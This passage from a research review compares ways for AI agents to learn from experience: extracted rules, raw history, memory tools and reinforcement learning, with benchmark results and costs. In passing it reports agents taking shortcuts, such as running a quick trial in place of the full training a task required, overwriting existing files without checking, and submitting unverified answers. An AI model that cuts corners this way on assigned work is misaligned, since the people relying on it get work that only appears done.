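A successful run contains a complete sequence of actions that works. A failed run rules out one sequence, but the agent must still guess which of many others would have worked, and even an accurate diagnosis may cover only one of several mistakes. That would explain the results, but the comparison is confounded by task difficulty. The successes came from tasks the model had solved in all three attempts, and the failures from tasks it had failed in all three. Lessons from easy tasks may suit more of the held-out tasks.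 Pairs of failed and successful runs at the same task, like those ExpeL used, would separate the effect of the outcome from that of the task.

Failures can produce useful lessons under better conditions. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a memory drawn from failures on 16 customer-service tasks and screened on 12 others. The memory raised success on 86 held-out tasks by 9 to 17 points. The agent used most versions of the memory on at least 78 of the 86 tasks. The only version that brought no improvement was one the agent never opened, so the gain probably came from the memory's content and not from a longer prompt.

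The gain appeared only where the held-out tasks still contained the kind of failure the memory addressed. The airline tasks had fewer such failures, and agents used the memory less on them. Sixteen failures could therefore be enough when the same mistake kept recurring, even though 800 were not enough in ALFWorld. The screening may also have helped by removing bad lessons before they reached the agent.

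### Lessons from other kinds of work

A lesson can also make an agent fail a task it would otherwise have solved, which researchers call negative transfer. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Transfer Learning*, looked for it in programming. They used six tests, ranging from short puzzles to repairs of real software and machine-learning research. For each test, the agent's memory contained only experience from other tests. The agent received the three memories most similar to its task, in one of four forms. These are the percentages of tasks that GPT-5-mini solved in at least one of three attempts:

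| Memory from other kinds of programming | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 52.3 |
| Commands and results from past runs | 53.4 |
| Workflows | 53.8 |
| Summaries | 54.6 |
| General insights | 56.0 |

Insights raised the score by 3.7 points, compared with 2.6 points with DeepSeek V3.2 and 1.8 with a large Qwen3 model. GPT-5-mini's success rate on a single attempt rose by only 1.9 points, from 43.5% to 45.4%, so a user who runs each task once would barely notice the difference.

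The lessons that transferred were mostly about how to work. In one case, an agent fixing a fault in Django, a widely used web framework, was given an insight from a puzzle test, which was to write a few small tests of its own. It solved the problem, which it had failed to do without memory. When GPT-5 classified what had helped in cases like this, specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5%. The advice to inspect, edit and then check applies to almost any program.

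Kim and colleagues also examined tasks that the agent solved without memory and failed with it. They identified three causes:

- **Misleading resemblance.** A memory looks similar to the task on the surface but comes from a problem with a different structure, and the agent adopts its assumptions.
- **False confidence from checks.** A memory about testing encourages the agent to trust its own superficial tests and overlook the actual requirements.
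- **Misplaced good practice.** The agent repeats a procedure that worked before, although the new task calls for something else.

One agent had to complete a small C++ program that converts ages between planets. It retrieved a workflow for writing a single file in R, copied the workflow's method of creating files, and overwrote the existing C++ files without checking how they were organised. Another agent retrieved sound advice to check that all the data was in place before starting a long experiment, but used it to justify a quick trial run instead of the full training that the task required.

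Customer-service and fact-checking agents show the same mixture of gains and losses. In 2023, ExpeL's rules from HotpotQA improved results on FEVER. *LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test with newer models, and ExpeL changed the FEVER score from 40% to 41% with GPT-4o-mini and from 39% to 32% with DeepSeek-V3.2. In the original study, GPT-4 first adapted the rules using solved FEVER examples, which may explain part of the difference. After learning from retail customer service, ExpeL lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on airline customer service from 32% to 26% but raised DeepSeek-V3.2's from 38% to 42%.

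LifeMem improved all four of these scores by six to nine points. It groups past runs by the steps they share, even when they come from different environments, and writes a skill for each group. Most of the gain remained when the agent received the skills without any past runs. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) also reports moderate gains when an agent used procedures learned from another user whose tasks covered mostly different subjects.

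### A procedure for the opposite goal

The most extreme case of negative transfer comes from ScienceWorld, the text game about school science. In *STRATA*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Hermes, an open-source agent with a built-in memory, on tasks about finding living things. An agent without memory solved them, but Hermes scored −100 with one DeepSeek model and −80 with a stronger one. Its memory had returned a detailed procedure for a task that looked similar but had the opposite goal, and Hermes followed it step by step.

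Similarity search is prone to this error. "Heat the tin until it melts" and "cool the tin until it solidifies" share most of their words and concern the same object, so their embeddings are close. Zhu and colleagues therefore tag each memory with its operation and object, and link memories whose operations are opposites, such as heating and cooling or creating and deleting. When the system retrieves one of a linked pair, it adds the other with a warning not to confuse them.

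With the links, STRATA's average score rose from 78.7 to 96.7 on ScienceWorld and from 89.5 to 98.6 on ALFWorld, where games also involve heating and cooling. On WebArena, which has few such opposites, the score rose by less than two points. This pattern suggests that the warnings themselves caused the gains.

The ScienceWorld test has only 23 tasks and allows negative scores, so two tasks going from −100 to 100 would raise the average by about 17 points. The warnings also depend on a handwritten list of two pairs of opposites. Neither pair distinguishes living things from anything else, so it isn't clear that the links would have prevented the Hermes failure. Hermes is also a separate agent framework, and some of its low scores may have causes other than memory. By contrast, a plain list of past summaries did better than no memory on every test in the study.

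### Concrete procedures and general advice

Zhu and colleagues describe a trade-off between concrete procedures and general advice. An agent can carry out a concrete procedure as written, so the procedure helps a lot when it fits the task and does more harm when it doesn't. General advice is safer, but the agent still has to work out what to do.

Kim and colleagues offer a small mathematical model of the same idea. They split the embedding of a memory m into a general part and a specific part:

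e(m) = g(m) + s(m)

They define its level of abstraction A as the general part's share of the total,

A = ‖g‖² ÷ (‖g‖² + ‖s‖²)

and model its usefulness for a new task x as

usefulness ∝ e(x)·g(m) − e(x)·s(m)

They derive from this that expected usefulness rises with A. However, they assume that the specific part of a memory acts only as noise on a new task, which is most of what they set out to prove. Their direct test found a small effect. On single attempts at three of the tests, the most general insights averaged 53.4% and the most specific 52.3%.

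The assumption is reasonable for an R procedure in a C++ project, but not when the new task is similar to the old one. Xu and colleagues drew their repair plans from earlier problems in the same software project, where file names and error messages can recur. An agent given only concrete, project-specific guidance solved 80 of 125 problems. It solved 76 with mid-level guidance and 73 with only general principles. Kim and colleagues found the reverse order across different kinds of programming, though the seven-problem gap in Xu and colleagues' results is small. With all the levels combined, the agent solved 100.

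Similarity to past work can therefore decide which kind of memory is useful, but two very similar tasks can still differ in the one respect that matters. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) examines agents playing puzzle games whose rules they have to discover. In one game, the direction of a control reversed between levels, and all three runs with Claude Opus 5 carried the old direction into the next level. Two of them then rewrote their programs so that the direction had to be set each time. The third corrected the value but carried the correction into the following level, where it was wrong again.

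The *Experience Rot* tests with a changing online service also included final tasks that depended on earlier experience. Agents succeeded 3% to 10% of the time with no experience and 97% to 100% of the time with experience that was still valid. When the experience was out of date, success fell to 46% after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten. The same weakness appeared whether the experience was stored in the conversation, a memory file, retrieved notes or a reusable script. Outdated experience was still better than none, but agents did worse on the new version of the service the more they had practised on the old one.

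### When memory does worse than no memory

Memory can also lower the average score on held-out tasks of the same kind. Li and colleagues built memories from 165 GAIA questions and tested them on 301 others. AgentKB and ExpGraph are systems for storing and retrieving past experience, and Mem0 and LightMem are more general memory tools. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Memory | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-Next-80B |
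|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 27.6 |
| ExpGraph | 47.5 | 27.2 |
| AgentKB | 46.5 | 28.9 |
| ReasoningBank | 46.2 | 26.9 |
| Mem0 | 44.9 | 25.9 |
| LightMem | 41.9 | 21.6 |
| XferAgent | 52.2 | 29.6 |

With GPT-5.6 Luna, all five rival methods did worse than no memory. ExpGraph fell short by only two questions and ReasoningBank by six, which could easily be chance. LightMem fell short by 19, which is harder to attribute to chance. The comparison may also be unfair to the rival systems, because Li and colleagues adapted them themselves.

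Another experiment in the same paper shows how noisy such scores are. The researchers tested the agent on 45 GAIA questions while changing two settings that turned out not to affect which memories it received. The score still varied between 46.7% and 57.8%, a difference of five questions.

XferAgent's advantage of 12 questions over no memory seems to depend on how it chooses memories. It ranks them by similarity to the task and by how well earlier tasks went when an agent had those memories in its prompt. Without the ranking by past results, its score fell to 48.2%, the same as with no memory. Drawing on earlier studies, *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) points out that a memory that has worked many times can still fail when conditions change.

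More elaborate selection doesn't always help. On three of their programming tests, Kim and colleagues had a model choose the best three of 20 candidate memories, and separately had it rewrite memories to fit the task. These methods scored 59.8% and 60.8%, better than using no memory but worse than the 63.0% from plain similarity search. The researchers suggest that a model can't easily predict at the start of a task what it will need twenty steps later.

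### Stronger models and other models' lessons

Qiu and colleagues found that, after learning from ten environments, the stronger model gained less from memory, perhaps because it already knew more. LifeMem raised GPT-4o-mini's average score from 28.8 to 44.1, but DeepSeek-V3.2's only from 41.1 to 48.0. Much of GPT-4o-mini's gain came from household and science games, where it had scored 10.6 without memory and may have lacked basic knowledge of the commands. On web browsing, all four memory methods lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's score, from 48.1 to between 32.8 and 34.3.

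Other results don't fit a simple rule about model strength. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, STRATA raised the weaker DeepSeek model's score on ALFWorld by 19.9 points and the stronger one's by 14.6, but the stronger model had less room to improve. On WebArena, where neither was near the maximum, the stronger model gained more, 11.2 points against 8.6. On GAIA, four of the five rival methods also hurt the much weaker Qwen model. Evo-Harness had helped Claude Opus 4.7 on software problems but not the weaker Sonnet 4.5. A model's prior knowledge of the task probably matters more than its general strength, as *SkillCenter*'s results suggested.

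If lessons mostly contain good working habits, one model's lessons should also help another. Kim and colleagues found that they help slightly. GPT-5-mini averaged 51.5% on single attempts at three tests without memory. It averaged 51.8% with lessons from DeepSeek V3.2, 52.8% with lessons from a Qwen3 model, and 54.3% with its own. Lessons from GPT-5-mini raised the other two models' scores by 1 to 1.5 points.

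Xu and colleagues saw a larger effect when they gave their plans to an agent with different tools and prompts. With the plans, it solved 33 problems it had previously failed and failed seven it had previously solved. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends reporting such losses separately, because a net gain, here 26, hides them. Xu and colleagues examined these seven cases and ten similar ones from their own agent. In eight of the 17, the plan covered only part of the necessary change. In the other nine, the plan was sound, but the agent departed from it or carried it out incorrectly.

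## Rules compared with raw history and with training

An agent can learn from its past runs without turning them into rules. The harness can keep the runs in the prompt as they are, or a developer can train the model on them. Both skip the step where a model may misread a failure and store a faulty lesson, and agents have been found to depend more on raw runs than on rules. Extracting rules is therefore worthwhile only if they work better, cost less or are easier to manage than the runs they came from.

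### Full history against notes and playbooks

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) has six tasks in which experience should help. (It is different from the CL-Bench used with Evo-Harness.) In each task, an agent works through a series of related problems about a codebase, a database, disease outbreaks, radio signals, sales or poker opponents. Each series has hidden patterns that a model can't have learned in training.

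In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of that budget it saves. If it remembers the price formats, it needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

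To separate learning from ability, the researchers ran each system on the same problems with and without memory:

gain = (average reward with memory − average reward without) ÷ (maximum reward − average reward without)

Suppose an agent averages 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1. Its gain is 0.15 ÷ 0.60, or 25%. A strong model that learns nothing from the series has a gain of zero. These are the average gains over the six tasks, in percent:

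| Memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 25.4 | 20.1 | 6.2 |
| Notes that the agent keeps updating | 18.2 | 7.8 | 9.4 |
| Coding agent that shortens its history (Claude Code or Codex) | 23.9 | 14.6 | – |
| Mem0 (retrieves short extracted memories) | – | 20.2 | – |
| ACE (playbook) | – | 8.6 | – |

In tests by Asawa and colleagues, Mem0 matched full history with GPT-5.4, and notes did slightly better than full history with Gemini, though within the margin of error. Their conclusion that keeping the history works better than dedicated memory systems is therefore too general. But ACE, the tested method most like ExpeL's rules, had less than half the gain of full history and cost $62.80 per run, compared with $18.40 for full history.

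The test gives full history an advantage it wouldn't have after a year of daily work, because each series has only a few dozen problems and the whole record usually fits in the prompt. Even so, the best system achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement, and no system learned much about the disease outbreaks.

Memory tools did better in a simulated job lasting 30 workdays. In *SCLATE*, Jung, Salekin and colleagues (2026) added Mem0 and two other tools to existing agents and compared them with the agents' built-in memory, using ten models. They conclude that an added tool does not reliably beat the built-in memory, although in their figures it did in 38 of 50 comparisons. The comparison did not include full history, so it can't show whether condensed memories are better than raw ones.

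### Whether raw experience leads to insight

When a model is given its full history, it has to work out for itself which parts apply to the new task. In *AHABENCH*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models do this on three kinds of long task, keeping the models' weights fixed and putting their experience in the prompt.

In the puzzle test, the agent reads an incomplete story and may ask a partner up to 20 questions to find the hidden explanation. After each puzzle, it receives the solution, an example of good questioning, its guess and its score. One reusable lesson might be to ask early whether an important object is what it seems. The researchers compared the agent's scores on a seventh puzzle with and without the records of six earlier ones.

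Qwen 3.6 Plus improved from 24.5 to 37.1 points out of 100. The other four models' changes were within the margin of error, which is wide because the test has only seven stories. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest final score, 44.4, but had gained only 2.8 points from the earlier puzzles, so a high final score is not evidence that a model learned much from experience.

The mathematics test varied what a solved example contained. Each new problem required the same computation as the example, with different inputs. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of the new problems when the example included an explanation and code, but 6% when it included only the answer. GPT-5.4 solved 78% and 34%, respectively. An answer alone is evidently much less useful than a worked procedure, but this is an easy test of transfer because a model could reuse the code with new numbers. The test also compares procedures with answers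 alone, rather than rules with complete runs.

In the third test, agents with summaries of their eight most recent actions ran a simulated vending business for a year. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro ended one version of the test with a profit of $495, but its cumulative profit averaged −$10 over the year because it recovered late. An agent that learns during use can therefore perform poorly for months and still finish with a good result.

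### Rules revised after use

The systems in these comparisons seldom return to a lesson to see whether it helped. In *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning*, Xiao, Lu and colleagues (2026) introduced ReHarness, which revises lessons after the agent has used them. For each new problem, the system does the following:

1. It retrieves the lessons from the five most similar earlier problems.
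2. The agent attempts the new problem with those lessons in its prompt.
3. A model rereads each lesson alongside the run it came from and the result of the new attempt. It rewrites the lesson so that it would have been more useful, but may add only information that was in the original run.
4. The model writes a lesson from the new attempt.

In the database task, an agent had learned that the prices it needed were in a column called "prc". After the migration, the correct prices were in "prc_v2", and the agent got a question wrong because it checked only the old column. The revised lesson was to list every column that might contain prices. Two questions later, the agent checked both columns and found the answer in two queries.

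Xiao and colleagues tested the system on Continual Learning Bench and two other benchmarks, MemoryBench (long writing tasks) and MemoryArena (linked tasks such as planning a trip). These are gains averaged over Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, in percent:

| Memory | Continual Learning Bench | MemoryBench | MemoryArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 5.9 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| ACE | 5.5 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
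| Five most similar past runs | 20.8 | 3.8 | 25.9 |
| Full history | 24.1 | 2.5 | 22.6 |
| ReHarness | 25.6 | 10.7 | 35.7 |

Raw history again did far better than ReasoningBank and ACE on two of the three tests. ReHarness did better still, which suggests that condensed lessons can compete with raw history if the system revises them. With Claude on Continual Learning Bench, the gain was 21.7% with ReHarness and 19.1% with raw history, but ReHarness gained only 14.4% without revision.

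ReHarness's advantage on that benchmark is only 1.5 points on average, and with Gemini it disappears. The larger gains on the other tests need confirmation from independent researchers. ReHarness also barely helped in poker, where a good decision can lose because of the cards, which makes the result a poor guide to revising a lesson. An agent with the full history can still look at the original hands.

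### Raw history and training under the same conditions

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues at Apple and UC San Diego, 2026) offers the most direct comparison between keeping history and updating weights. It uses Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, with reasoning mode off, and 109 tasks from four environments: 22 repairs to one software project, 21 file-handling tasks in AppWorld, 22 measurement tasks in ScienceWorld and 44 faulty queries to one financial database.

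The agent attempted each new task 16 times, and its score was the share of attempts that succeeded. It learned from the task only after these attempts, so each score reflects what it had learned from earlier tasks. It then made 16 unscored attempts, learned again and moved on to the next task. The researchers repeated the experiment with five task orders.

They tested four ways to keep past runs within a limit of about 76,000 tokens. The best kept one successful run per task and stopped adding runs when the next one no longer fitted. For training, they used reinforcement learning to adjust an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. As with the mathematics models trained to use Python, the algorithm compared each attempt's reward with the average for its group, here of 16. These are the average success rates in percent:

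| Environment | No learning | Reinforcement learning | Best history policy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs | 13.4 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| AppWorld | 57.7 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 74.5 |
| ScienceWorld | 15.6 | 31.8 | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Database queries | 28.5 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Mean | 28.8 | 37.0 | 49.4 | 51.6 |

Keeping past runs improved the mean by 20.6 points, two and a half times as much as reinforcement learning did. Adding reinforcement learning to the best history policy gained only 2.2 more points and made the agent worse on AppWorld. Training helped more with a weaker policy that also kept failed runs, adding 6.3 points and improving the result in all 20 combinations of environment and task order.

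Each environment had only 21 to 44 tasks, so training had little to learn from. On the database, which had the most tasks, reinforcement learning alone slightly outperformed history. Training might do better relative to history with more tasks, but the environments differ in too many ways to be sure. The type of training also matters. A method called self-distillation, in which the model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has seen feedback or a successful attempt, lowered the mean to 27.1%.

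Mirtaheri and colleagues tested raw runs rather than extracted rules, so that the quality of a model's summaries would not affect the comparison. Their results therefore set a standard for rule-learning systems to meet under the same conditions, but don't show whether one would meet it.

Rules might work better or worse than raw history. Under the policies that kept failed runs, the history had room for only three to six of the 21 earlier software tasks by the end, while a short list of rules could cover all 21. But rules leave out the exact commands that a small model may need to copy.

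### Skipped checks

Past runs changed how the agents worked as well as how often they succeeded. Agents given past runs searched the software project less, and on AppWorld they almost stopped reading the documentation. This saves time because the documentation stays the same from task to task.

The agents also skipped checks that depended on the current task. On the database, they increasingly submitted a corrected query without running any query first. On the final task of one series, this happened in all 16 attempts with history, while the agent without learning ran a query in all 16 of its attempts. All of these attempts failed because the grader expected the rows in an order that the task did not specify, so the missing check made no difference there, though it could easily matter on other tasks.

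Adding reinforcement learning to the history partly restored the checks. On the database, the agents ran fewer queries at first but later moved back towards their original rate. On AppWorld, they read back the results of their changes more often but still rarely looked up documentation. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that past runs lead agents to take shortcuts, while reinforcement learning makes them less likely to take the ones that lead to failure.

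In one AppWorld task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill among four people. It succeeded in 10 of 16 attempts with history alone and in all 16 with history and training. In one attempt with history alone, it asked each of three roommates for $31.25 and submitted without checking. In one with both, it calculated the correct share, $29.75, and read back the three requests before submitting.

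The checks can't account for the whole difference, since only seven of those 16 successful attempts included one. The researchers did not run a version that required or prevented checks, so it is unclear how much they contributed to success. Skipping checks is still a concern, and it resembles the finding in *The Memory Trap* that memories of harmless sessions can lead agents to do so. A rule to run a query before submitting would be easy to write, but no one has tested whether agents with a long history would follow it.

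### Experience from another environment

Mirtaheri and colleagues also tested the final agents in environments where they hadn't learned. Past runs from each of the other three environments improved software repairs but made the agent worse on AppWorld. Agents that kept both their past runs and their adapter showed the same pattern. The adapter alone had mixed effects.

These tests used one task order and two history policies, so the size of the effects is uncertain. They also don't show which habits carried over. The agent without learning solved 58% of the AppWorld tasks but only 13% of the software repairs, so scores could drop further on AppWorld.

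Training can also narrow what an agent can do within one environment. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Palmeira Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate successful expert runs on some types of ALFWorld task and tested them on others as well. In this test, retrieval means adding two relevant past runs to the prompt. With Ministral 3-8B, another small model, the success rates in percent were:

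| Method | Types used in training | Other types |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, no training | 54.8 | 47.5 |
| Training, no retrieval | 98.6 | 34.4 |
| Training, with retrieval only during the test | 97.3 | 67.2 |
| Training and testing with retrieval | 97.3 | 88.5 |

The trained agent was nearly perfect on familiar types of task but did worse on new ones than an untrained agent with two past runs. Training it with past runs in the prompt evidently taught it to use them, even on new types of task. However, although the agent had not practised the new types, the retrieved runs included expert solutions to them.

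### Learning rules and weights together

In *Joint Learning of Experiential Rules and Policies for Large Language Model Agents*, Ye and Yu (2026) combined ExpeL-style rules with reinforcement learning. Their method, JERP, uses the same attempts to update both. Each round has six steps:

1. The program selects the highest-scoring rules for a task and puts them in the prompt.
2. The agent attempts the task eight times with those rules.
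3. Reinforcement learning compares the eight rewards and adjusts the agent's weights in favor of the better attempts.
4. A frozen language model reads the rules, the eight attempts and earlier successes at the same task. It can add, edit, upvote or downvote a rule, as in ExpeL, or merge rules that overlap.
5. The program updates the scores and deletes any rule whose score is too low. A merged rule takes the highest score of the rules it replaces.
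6. The program saves the successful attempts for later comparisons.

Suppose an agent has to heat an egg, and two of its eight attempts succeed because it walks to the microwave before using it. Training makes the actions in those two attempts more likely, and the frozen model might add a rule to go to an appliance before using it. With that rule in the prompt, more of the next eight attempts may succeed, which would give training more good examples.

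The rules can also help when every attempt fails. If all eight rewards are zero, each equals the average, so comparing them provides no training signal. The frozen model can still compare the failures with an earlier success and write a rule.

JERP completed 61.5% of ALFWorld games, compared with 57.8% for the same kind of reinforcement learning without rules. On WebShop, it raised the success rate from 56.2% to 64.1%, but the average reward barely changed. Its largest gain in ALFWorld was on cleaning tasks, from 50.7% to 65.4%. It did worse than training alone on simple placing tasks and lamp tasks.

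Most of the improvement came from training, since a ReAct agent without training completed only 12.8% of the ALFWorld games. The rules accounted for 3.7 points of the improvement. When Ye and Yu stopped updating the rules after the initial stage, the agent improved more slowly, which suggests that the rules need to change as the agent does. They did not test an agent trained with raw past runs in its prompt, so JERP's results don't show that rules work better than raw history during training. JERP also keeps a separate list of rules for each task, so it is unclear what rules an agent should receive for a task it has never practised.

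In *EvolveR*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had the agent write its own rules and trained it to search for them when it needed them. Each rule has a score:

score = (successes after use + 1) ÷ (uses + 2)

A new rule starts with a score of 0.5. If the agent uses it eight times and succeeds twice, the score falls to 0.3. The system removes rules whose scores fall below a set limit. This score is a more direct test of a rule than ExpeL's votes, but a rule that comes up mostly on easy tasks will score well even if it doesn't help.

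Wu and colleagues found that a model with 3 billion parameters did better with rules it wrote itself than with rules from a stronger model. Smaller models had more trouble writing useful rules. In ExpeL, by contrast, rules from the stronger GPT-4 helped gpt-3.5-turbo more than its own rules did.

### Cost, inspection and removal

Success rates are only one reason to choose a method. The options also differ in how much text the model has to read, what they cost to run and how easily a person can correct them:

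| Method | Context needed | Main computing cost | Inspection | Removing a bad lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Grows with every task | Reading the history at each step | Possible but slow | Find and delete the runs that show it |
| A few retrieved runs | Limited by the number of runs | Reading those runs | Possible but slow | Find and delete the runs that show it |
| Rules | Usually short | Writing and revising the rules | Easy | Edit or delete the rule |
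| Weight updates | None for past experience | Repeated attempts and training | Very difficult | Retrain or restore earlier weights |
| Rules and weight updates | Usually short | Both of the above | Easy for the rules only | Delete the rule and possibly retrain |

Using rules instead of full history can reduce cost by much less than it reduces token use. In one run through Continual Learning Bench with Claude, ReHarness used about 42 million tokens, compared with 142 million for full history, but the run still cost about $254, compared with $314. The saving was smaller because ReHarness generated nearly ten times as much text, and output tokens cost more than input tokens.

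Retrieving five raw runs cost only $85 but produced a smaller gain than ReHarness, 16.5% compared with 21.7%. Retrieval may be the better choice for a developer with a limited budget. Rules become more economical when an agent writes them once and reuses them across many tasks, as ExpeL does.

Training takes a lot of computation up front, but the agent doesn't have to reread its experience afterwards. In the Apple study, reinforcement learning used 32 attempts and eight weight updates per task. The agents that only kept history also made 32 attempts, but in ordinary use they could save a run after a single attempt. Training also requires access to the model's weights.

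Deleting a rule or a run takes effect on the next task, but a person could need hours to find the right run in 76,000 tokens of history. An adapter is easy to switch off, but only as a whole.

Lessons are harder to remove when a method combines memory with training, because training the model with a lesson in its prompt can build the habit into its weights, where it remains after the text is deleted. Mirtaheri and colleagues removed the past runs from an agent that had learned with both history and reinforcement learning. Its success rate on software tasks it had already practised fell from 43.8% to 32.1%, still well above the 13.4% average for the agent without learning in the main experiment.
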